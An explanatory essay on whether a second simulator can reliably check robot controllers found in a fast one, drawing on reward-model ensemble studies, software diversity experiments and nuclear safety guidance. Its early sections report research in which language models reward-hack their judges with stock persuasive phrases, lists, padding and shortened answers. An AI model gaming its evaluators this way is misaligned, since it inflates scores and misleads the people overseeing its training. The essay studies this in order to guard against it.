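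### Language models trained against several judges

Researchers have tested this kind of joint search with reward models. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between responses to predict which response they would prefer. Developers train a language model to get high scores from it, much as a robotics engineer trains a controller in the fast model. The language model often learns to exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different errors.

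Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the best. Judging each response by its lowest score from the five models, which resembles requiring a plan to pass in every simulator, practically eliminated overoptimization. So did subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. Plain averaging failed when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

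The ensemble was less effective with reinforcement learning, in which the language model changes in response to the scores. Using the lowest score and penalizing disagreement each reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for straying from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times larger and noticeably reduced performance. The ensemble's weaker results are consistent with the idea that it helps less when the scores steer the search than when they are used only to pick from random attempts. But reinforcement learning also tends to move the language model much further from its starting point, which could explain some of the difference.

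The set-up also favoured ensembles because the training labels contained no systematic mistake for all five reward models to learn. The gold model produced the labels, and Coste and colleagues added mistakes to them only at random. Labels from people could well contain systematic mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences to examine which differences between reward models matter. Developers usually make a reward model by pretraining a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tuning it on people's choices. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

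On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining with the one that picked a summary also scored it higher than the others did. So models with more in common were more likely to approve each other's overrated choices, even though they all looked about equally good on ordinary cases. An engineer with two simulators is in a similar position.

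When reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries picked by an ensemble whose members had different pretraining beat the original language model's summaries 90 percent of the time. The rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3 percent for the average single reward model. The gains were smaller when the task was to write factually accurate summaries, probably because every reward model gave short summaries higher scores.

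Eisenstein and colleagues also identified several exploits that no ensemble prevented. After the language model was trained to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8 percent in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the model was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all five reward models in the ensemble rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the language model towards outputs unlike any in the human data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Two robot simulators tuned on recordings of ordinary walking could likewise make the same error as each other when an optimizer finds an unusual gait.

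*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an argument for averaging reward models. It proves that if a reward model's scores are close to the true scores on the original language model's outputs, improvements in its score carry over to the true score. It also shows that an ensemble's average converges on such a model. But averaging reduces error only to the extent that the members' errors differ.

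Two experiments from 2026 used judges from different companies, which should differ more than reward models with different seeds. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. Four language models from different families, including the one being trained, each gave a probability that the answer was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities, so a very low probability from one judge would have reduced it sharply. Accuracy rose at first, but then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single judge. The model had learned stock phrases that raised the probabilities given by most of the judges. With a single judge, its answers had included claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

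The correct answers to these problems are known, so the collapse can't be a measurement error. Giving the judge the correct answers to 1 percent of the problems largely prevented the collapse, which suggests that a small amount of ground truth can help more than several extra judges. The experiment covered only one small language model and one kind of problem.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to the usual practice with simulators, because they trained against one judge and checked the results with others not used in training. The training judge marked answers to medical and science questions against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. The other judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, used the same rubric.

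The separate checkers exposed a lot of reward hacking when the training judge was weak. Early in the medical training, all three checkers rejected 39 percent of the rubric items for which the language model had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. With a stronger training judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many wrong awards of credit, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. For example, both judges accepted answers that met only part of a requirement.

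The checkers were much less useful against errors in the rubric itself. With the rubric, they preferred the language model trained with the stronger judge over the original on 86 percent of the medical questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was for including something, so adding material could raise an answer's score a lot, and mistakes in that material would lower it only a little. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the checkers are also language models and may share other errors that this comparison can't reveal.

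*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) draws a similar lesson for software that AI writes and tests. Even a large ensemble of models from different vendors judges a program against a specification the models didn't write. The paper also cites evidence that more capable language models make more similar errors. If the same were true of simulators, two very good ones would be right more often but worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

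### How far this applies to physical simulators

One reason to be careful about applying these results to robots is that in most of the experiments, the optimizer received scores from every member of the ensemble. Those experiments are good evidence about what happens when engineers train in both simulators, but much weaker evidence about a second simulator that the optimizer has never used. Mahmoud and colleagues did keep the checkers separate in their experiment, and the checkers caught many of the training judge's errors.

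Reward models also learn nearly everything from examples, so nothing prevents their scores from being absurd on unfamiliar text. A physics simulator calculates unfamiliar movements from the same laws of motion as familiar ones, which probably makes its errors smaller and easier to explain. But its contact and motor models can still be badly wrong outside the range engineers tested them in. Learned simulators, like those Singh trained on recordings of a walking robot, are more similar to reward models.

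The members of an ensemble are also usually about equally good, while a higher-fidelity simulator should lack many of the fast model's errors. This is a reason to expect a lower s for simulators. But most of these studies relied on another model for the final evaluation, even though a language model's answers are much easier to check than a robot's movements. None of their figures is an estimate of s for a pair of simulators, so using one in the formula would be a guess.

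## How can a second simulator be made a stronger check, and how much should its approval count?

An engineer can lower s, the rate at which the second simulator passes the fast model's bad plans, by choosing a simulator that differs from the fast model where that model is most likely to be wrong. The engineer can also estimate s, but only by trying some plans that the second simulator rejected.

### Choosing where the simulators differ

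Programs written by separate authors don't necessarily differ in useful ways. Salako and Strigini distinguish between keeping teams apart and "forcing" diversity, for example by requiring different architectures or development methods. Of the two, only forcing diversity can avoid Eckhardt and Lee's pessimistic result.

Changing the programming language is a weak way to force diversity. In the experiments Bishop reviewed, programmers seemed to make fewer mistakes in highly structured languages such as Ada than in assembler, but the choice of language had little effect on how many design or specification faults the versions shared.

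When a company uses a computer model to argue that a reactor is safe, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts comparison with another model if tests against the real world aren't practicable. According to ONR's guide for inspectors, *Assurance of validity of data and models*, the other model should have independent developers and also a sufficiently different numerical method or physical basis. ONR expects independent checks only of the parts that are poorly validated or very uncertain, not a complete second analysis.

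To find those parts, nuclear engineers often list the physical processes that matter most to the result and compare the list with the available test data. An engineer could do the same for the walking controller that drags its feet:

| What the controller relies on | Fast model | Useful difference in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Grip when a foot meets the floor at a shallow angle | Point foot, one contact law | Foot with an area and a soft sole, different contact law |
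| Timing of impacts | Long time steps | Different numerical method, much shorter steps |
| Motor torque at high speed | Manufacturer's limits | Limits from a separate measurement under load |
| Speed of reaction | No delay | Delay measured on the robot |

Changing the physics engine deals with the first two rows but not the last two, because the engineer supplies the numbers in those. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reports a similar warning in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software: any work that the teams complete before their versions diverge can still cause common errors. Measuring the motors once and copying the result into both simulators is an example of such work. A colleague could measure the motors again with different equipment, or work out the torque from recordings of the robot's movements.

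An option that takes less work is to run the same simulator several times with slightly different inputs, which Ashmore and colleagues call data diversity. It relies on the observation that the faults remaining in good software tend to affect only small parts of the input space. Suppose the controller gains its extra grip only when a foot lands at 12 degrees. Changing the slope of the floor slightly might then make the robot fall even in the fast model. But if both simulators make the motors too strong at every speed, small changes won't reveal the error.

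The engineer can also make the second simulator pessimistic, for example by giving the floor less grip than anyone has measured. It will then reject more good plans as well as more bad ones. Suppose the change lowers the share of good plans it passes from 0.9 to 0.6, and the share of bad plans it passes, s, from 0.3 to 0.05. The check then cuts the ratio of bad plans to good ones to a twelfth of its original value, rather than a third.

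Whether an assumption is pessimistic depends on the plan. Low friction is a hard test for a robot that pushes off strongly, but it helps one that drags its feet, because they are less likely to catch on the floor and trip it. ONR likewise tells inspectors to be cautious of blanket claims that an assumption is conservative. The engineer would have to test the controller with both very low and very high friction.

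### Checks of a different kind

Besides comparing two programs, developers can find errors by adding self-checks, which test whether a program's own intermediate results make sense. For *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall asked 24 programmers to write such checks for programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. The programmers first worked from the specification alone, then added checks after reading the code. Their checks revealed faults that voting among 28 versions on a million inputs had missed.

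Voting compares only final outputs, while a self-check can examine intermediate calculations. This helps particularly in the launch interceptor task, where an "or" often keeps an internal error from changing the output. But the programmers varied greatly in their ability to write good checks, and many checks raised false alarms.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of how well such checks can work. Ashmore and colleagues describe a naval command and control program of about 8,000 lines, written by professionals in the 1980s. The program tested its own results and switched to an alternative routine if a test failed. This dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74 percent. The figure depends on the alternative routines as well as the tests, so it doesn't show how many errors the tests alone detected.

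Many of the checks on a simulator come from physics. The simulated can sped up from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it, which raised its kinetic energy about 12,000-fold. An energy check would have flagged that step without a second simulator. An engineer could also check that friction on each foot never exceeds μN, the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot to the floor. The foot-dragging controller would fail this check in the fast model if the error gave its feet more grip than the friction law allows.

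An engineer can also calculate limits on a whole movement. On level ground, only friction pushes the robot forward, and over several steps the upward force from the floor equals the robot's weight on average. The average forward acceleration therefore can't exceed μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.5, the robot needs at least 0.6 seconds to reach 3 metres per second from a standstill. A controller that does it in 0.4 seconds must be exploiting an error in the simulation.

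These checks can also produce false alarms. An engine such as MuJoCo relaxes a contact law by design, so a strict test of that law would fail all the time, and the engineer must allow some tolerance. More seriously, the checks assume the friction coefficient is correct. If the real floor has a μ of 0.3, a controller that needs 0.5 will pass every check and still slip.

Tests against known exact solutions have the same limitation. A block on a slope should start to slide when the tangent of the slope's angle exceeds μ, which is at about 27 degrees if μ is 0.5. Failing this test shows that a simulator has a fault, but a simulator may still pass with the wrong μ. ONR accepts such benchmarks as an additional test, and notes that they generally don't assess the physical modelling.

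Measurements can expose a wrong μ even when both simulators use it. ONR prefers measurements where practicable, and describes tests of single processes as well as the whole system. For the robot, an engineer could pull one foot across flooring samples at shallow angles, and also record the whole robot walking. The measurements have to cover the conditions the engineer will simulate, so a recording of normal walking wouldn't validate how the simulator models a dragging foot.

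An engineer can also make a simulator match measurements by adjusting it after seeing them or by leaving out data that doesn't fit. ONR warns inspectors about both. It favours blind tests, in which the people running the model don't know the measured result, though it says such tests are rare. A robotics team could get much of the benefit by withholding some recordings from whoever tunes the simulators.

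### Estimating s from real trials

Checks like these can lower s, but only real trials can measure it. A project's ordinary records aren't enough, because engineers don't try the plans that the second simulator rejects.

Suppose 1,000 plans have passed in the fast model, and the second simulator approves 600 of them and rejects 400. The engineers try the 600 on the robot, and 150 fail. If all 400 rejected plans were also bad, the second simulator passed 150 of 550 bad plans, so s is 27 percent. If all 400 were good, it passed every bad plan, so s is 100 percent. The records are consistent with any value of s in between.

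The engineers could estimate s by trying a random sample of the rejected plans. If they try 40 of the 400 and 35 fail, then about 350 of the 400 were bad, and s is about 150/500, or 30 percent.

In the records, 25 percent of the approved plans failed. As long as the search and the simulators stay the same, that is also the risk for the next approved plan, so the engineers can work it out without s. They do need s to judge whether the second simulator is worth running and to predict how the risk will change if the search starts to produce more bad plans.

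Suppose that engineers have found n bad plans that the fast model passed, and that the second simulator rejects all of them. The chance of this is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5 percent gives an upper bound on s:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the second simulator rejects all of sixty bad plans, engineers can be 95 percent confident that s, the share of bad plans it passes, is at most 5 percent. If it rejects all of 300, the bound falls to 1 percent. If it passes just one of the sixty, the bound is nearly 8 percent. Engineers learn that a plan is bad only by trying it, so if half the fast model's plans are bad, they need about 120 trials to find sixty bad ones.

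The test numbers for reactor protection software in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) follow from the same calculation. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 99 percent confidence, the software has to pass about 46,000 tests without failing. For 50 percent confidence, about 7,000 are enough.

The guide also sets conditions for such tests, and they matter just as much for robots. The mix of tests should match the mix of real demands, one test must not affect another, and the system tested should be the one people will use. Sixty controllers from a single training run would probably break the second condition. If they all make the robot drag its feet in the same way, they are closer to one test than to sixty. The engineers would do better to take each controller from a separate search, and to measure s again after any major change to either simulator.

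The trials must also be safe. A small quadruped can fall on a mat, and a humanoid can wear loose belts like those used for the robot fashion show. If a belt takes the robot's weight, the engineers must count that run as a fall. Some failures, such as a fall onto a person, are too dangerous to try with a real robot. Engineers could use a third simulator instead, as the driving researchers did, but their estimate of s would then leave out any error that all three simulators share.

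Even a careful estimate of s can fail when the search changes. Suppose the second simulator rejects every exploit that relies on friction and passes every exploit that relies on overheated motors. If only 1 in 100 of the old bad plans overheats the motors, s is 1 percent, and a sample of sixty has a 55 percent chance of including no such plans. In that case, the engineers would correctly report that s is below 5 percent. If they now reward speed more heavily and half the new bad plans overheat the motors, s rises to 50 percent without any change to the simulators. A bound from old plans therefore applies to a new search only if that search finds much the same kinds of exploit.

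### Why testing can't establish independence

Sixty trials can show that s is fairly low, but not that the simulators fail independently. If each simulator wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 bad plans, independence means that s is also 1 in 1,000. Even to show that s is no higher than that, engineers would need about 3,000 bad plans from the fast model, and the second simulator would have to reject them all.

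*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much reliability estimates for software that must almost never fail can depend on assuming that versions fail independently. In its example, three versions vote once a second, and each has a one in a million chance of failing on any vote. If they fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the same failure rates are consistent with any chance from zero to about 1 in 100.

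To see why testing can't easily narrow that range, write the probability that two versions both fail as

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + D,

where D is the part due to dependence. Engineers can estimate the product from the failure rates of the individual versions. But to show that D is negligible, they have to measure coincident failures directly, down to the failure rate that the whole system must meet. That would take about as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate, so the assumption of independence would save them nothing.

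In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would have about a 92 percent chance of seeing no coincident failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. No feasible experiment can therefore confirm independence in extremely reliable programs, although experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can refute it in fairly unreliable ones.

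This matters a great deal when a failure could kill someone and nobody can run enough trials. Butler and Finelli saw only one solution, which was to find a formula for the system's failure rate that used only quantities engineers can estimate with a moderate amount of testing. The issue matters less for a robot that may safely fall once in a thousand runs, because its builders can test it.

### A check that might be perfect

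Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, derived such a formula for one kind of system. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no faults.

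Littlewood and Rushby therefore asked how likely the simple channel, B, is to have any fault at all, instead of how often it fails. They call B "perfect" if it will never fail in operation, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The plant is in danger only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

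P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= pA × pB.

The two probabilities can be multiplied even though the channels' failures may be dependent. If B failed on a particular demand, that demand would probably be a hard one, so A would be more likely to fail on it too. But B's imperfection is a fact about the whole channel, whichever demand arrives, so it doesn't change the probability that A fails on this one. The calculation pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, both fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

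In practice nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and doubts about the two can be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, an assessor may also start to doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that something common to both channels is wrong, such as the safety requirements. The bound becomes approximately

C + pA × pB.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C. In the example, this doubles the bound to 2 in 100,000. Cutting pB tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, would then lower the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from C.

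The same reasoning can apply to a plan that has passed in the fast model. Let q be the probability that the plan is bad, and pB the probability that the second simulator would pass at least one bad plan within a stated range of conditions. The probability that the plan is bad and the second simulator approves it is at most q × pB + C, where C accounts for anything common to both simulators. If q is 0.5, pB is 0.1 and C is negligible, this upper limit is 5 percent.

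The multiplication works only if the search has never used the second simulator and nobody has fitted the fast model to it. Otherwise an error in the second simulator also makes a bad plan more likely.

No general robot simulator could be perfect. MuJoCo, Drake and Bullet all have known errors in how they model contact, so pB is 1 and the second simulator gets no credit under the bound.

A much narrower check might qualify, because it only has to avoid passing bad plans and may reject any number of good ones. Suppose the range covers only a slow crawl on dry, level floors. The check could pass a plan only if the robot's centre of mass always stays well inside the area between its standing feet, no foot needs more than half the grip measured on the most slippery floor in the range, and no motor needs more than half its measured torque. The program could be short enough for engineers to prove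 that it applies these rules correctly.

Such a proof wouldn't establish that the rules are sufficient. A loose floor tile could tip the robot over even though the plan satisfied every rule. Littlewood and Rushby likewise note that a proof about software is only as good as the specification. The value of pB would therefore be a judgement based on proof, testing and measurement, and a single false acceptance within the range would disprove the claim of perfection. The check would also reject every trot, run and backflip, so it couldn't help with most controllers that need a simulator.

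Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail but only extremely rarely. If a quasi-perfect channel's failure rate is at most ε, the probability that both channels fail is at most pA × pB + ε. This standard is more realistic for software but less helpful for a simulator, because a failure rate of ε on ordinary plans is little guide to the failure rate on the unusual plans that an optimizer finds.

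### How regulators limit the credit

Safety engineers often account for dependence with a common-cause factor, β, the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other. For two simulators, β is s, and for Knight and Leveson's average pair of programs it was about 1 in 54. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 5 percent, both fail together about once in 20,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands.

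Regulators also limit what companies may claim. Under ONR's guide to computer-based safety systems, companies can claim at best one failure in 10,000 demands for any single system, or about 3 in 10 without a strong justification. When several less rigorously developed systems reduce the risk in the same chain of events, their claimed combined failure probability should be no lower than about 1 in 10, however many there are. An engineer who adds a third and fourth simulator should be equally reluctant to multiply their miss rates.

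The guide says that whether companies can multiply the failure probabilities claimed for two complex computer-based systems "remains an open question". Sizewell B needed a combined failure probability of 1 in 10 million, typically 1 in 1,000 for the primary system multiplied by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still expects such a backup when a claim goes beyond the limit for one computer-based system. It may accept two diverse computer-based systems instead, but only after a case-by-case analysis of the research, precedents and possible common causes of failure.

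Aviation guidance is also cautious. According to Ashmore and colleagues, DO-178C notes that there is usually no way to measure how dissimilar two versions are, so developers normally treat dissimilarity as extra protection on top of the standard's other requirements. Ashmore and colleagues also quote a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide that describes diversity as a possible source of assurance beyond good design and quality control. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) is about design defects that could cause shared failures in digital control systems.

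These limits apply to control and protection systems, not to simulators. Under ONR's guide to calculation models, inspectors judge how much weight a comparison deserves, and the guide sets no figure. An engineer could still apply a similar rule and give the second simulator no numerical credit, assuming s = 1, until trials have included plans that it rejected. If half the plans from the fast model are bad and the second simulator passes 90 percent of the good ones, an approved plan would then have an assumed 53 percent chance of being bad. If the second simulator rejected all of sixty representative bad plans, the engineer could lower that figure to about 5 percent. Lowering it further would require more trials, however different the two simulators appear.
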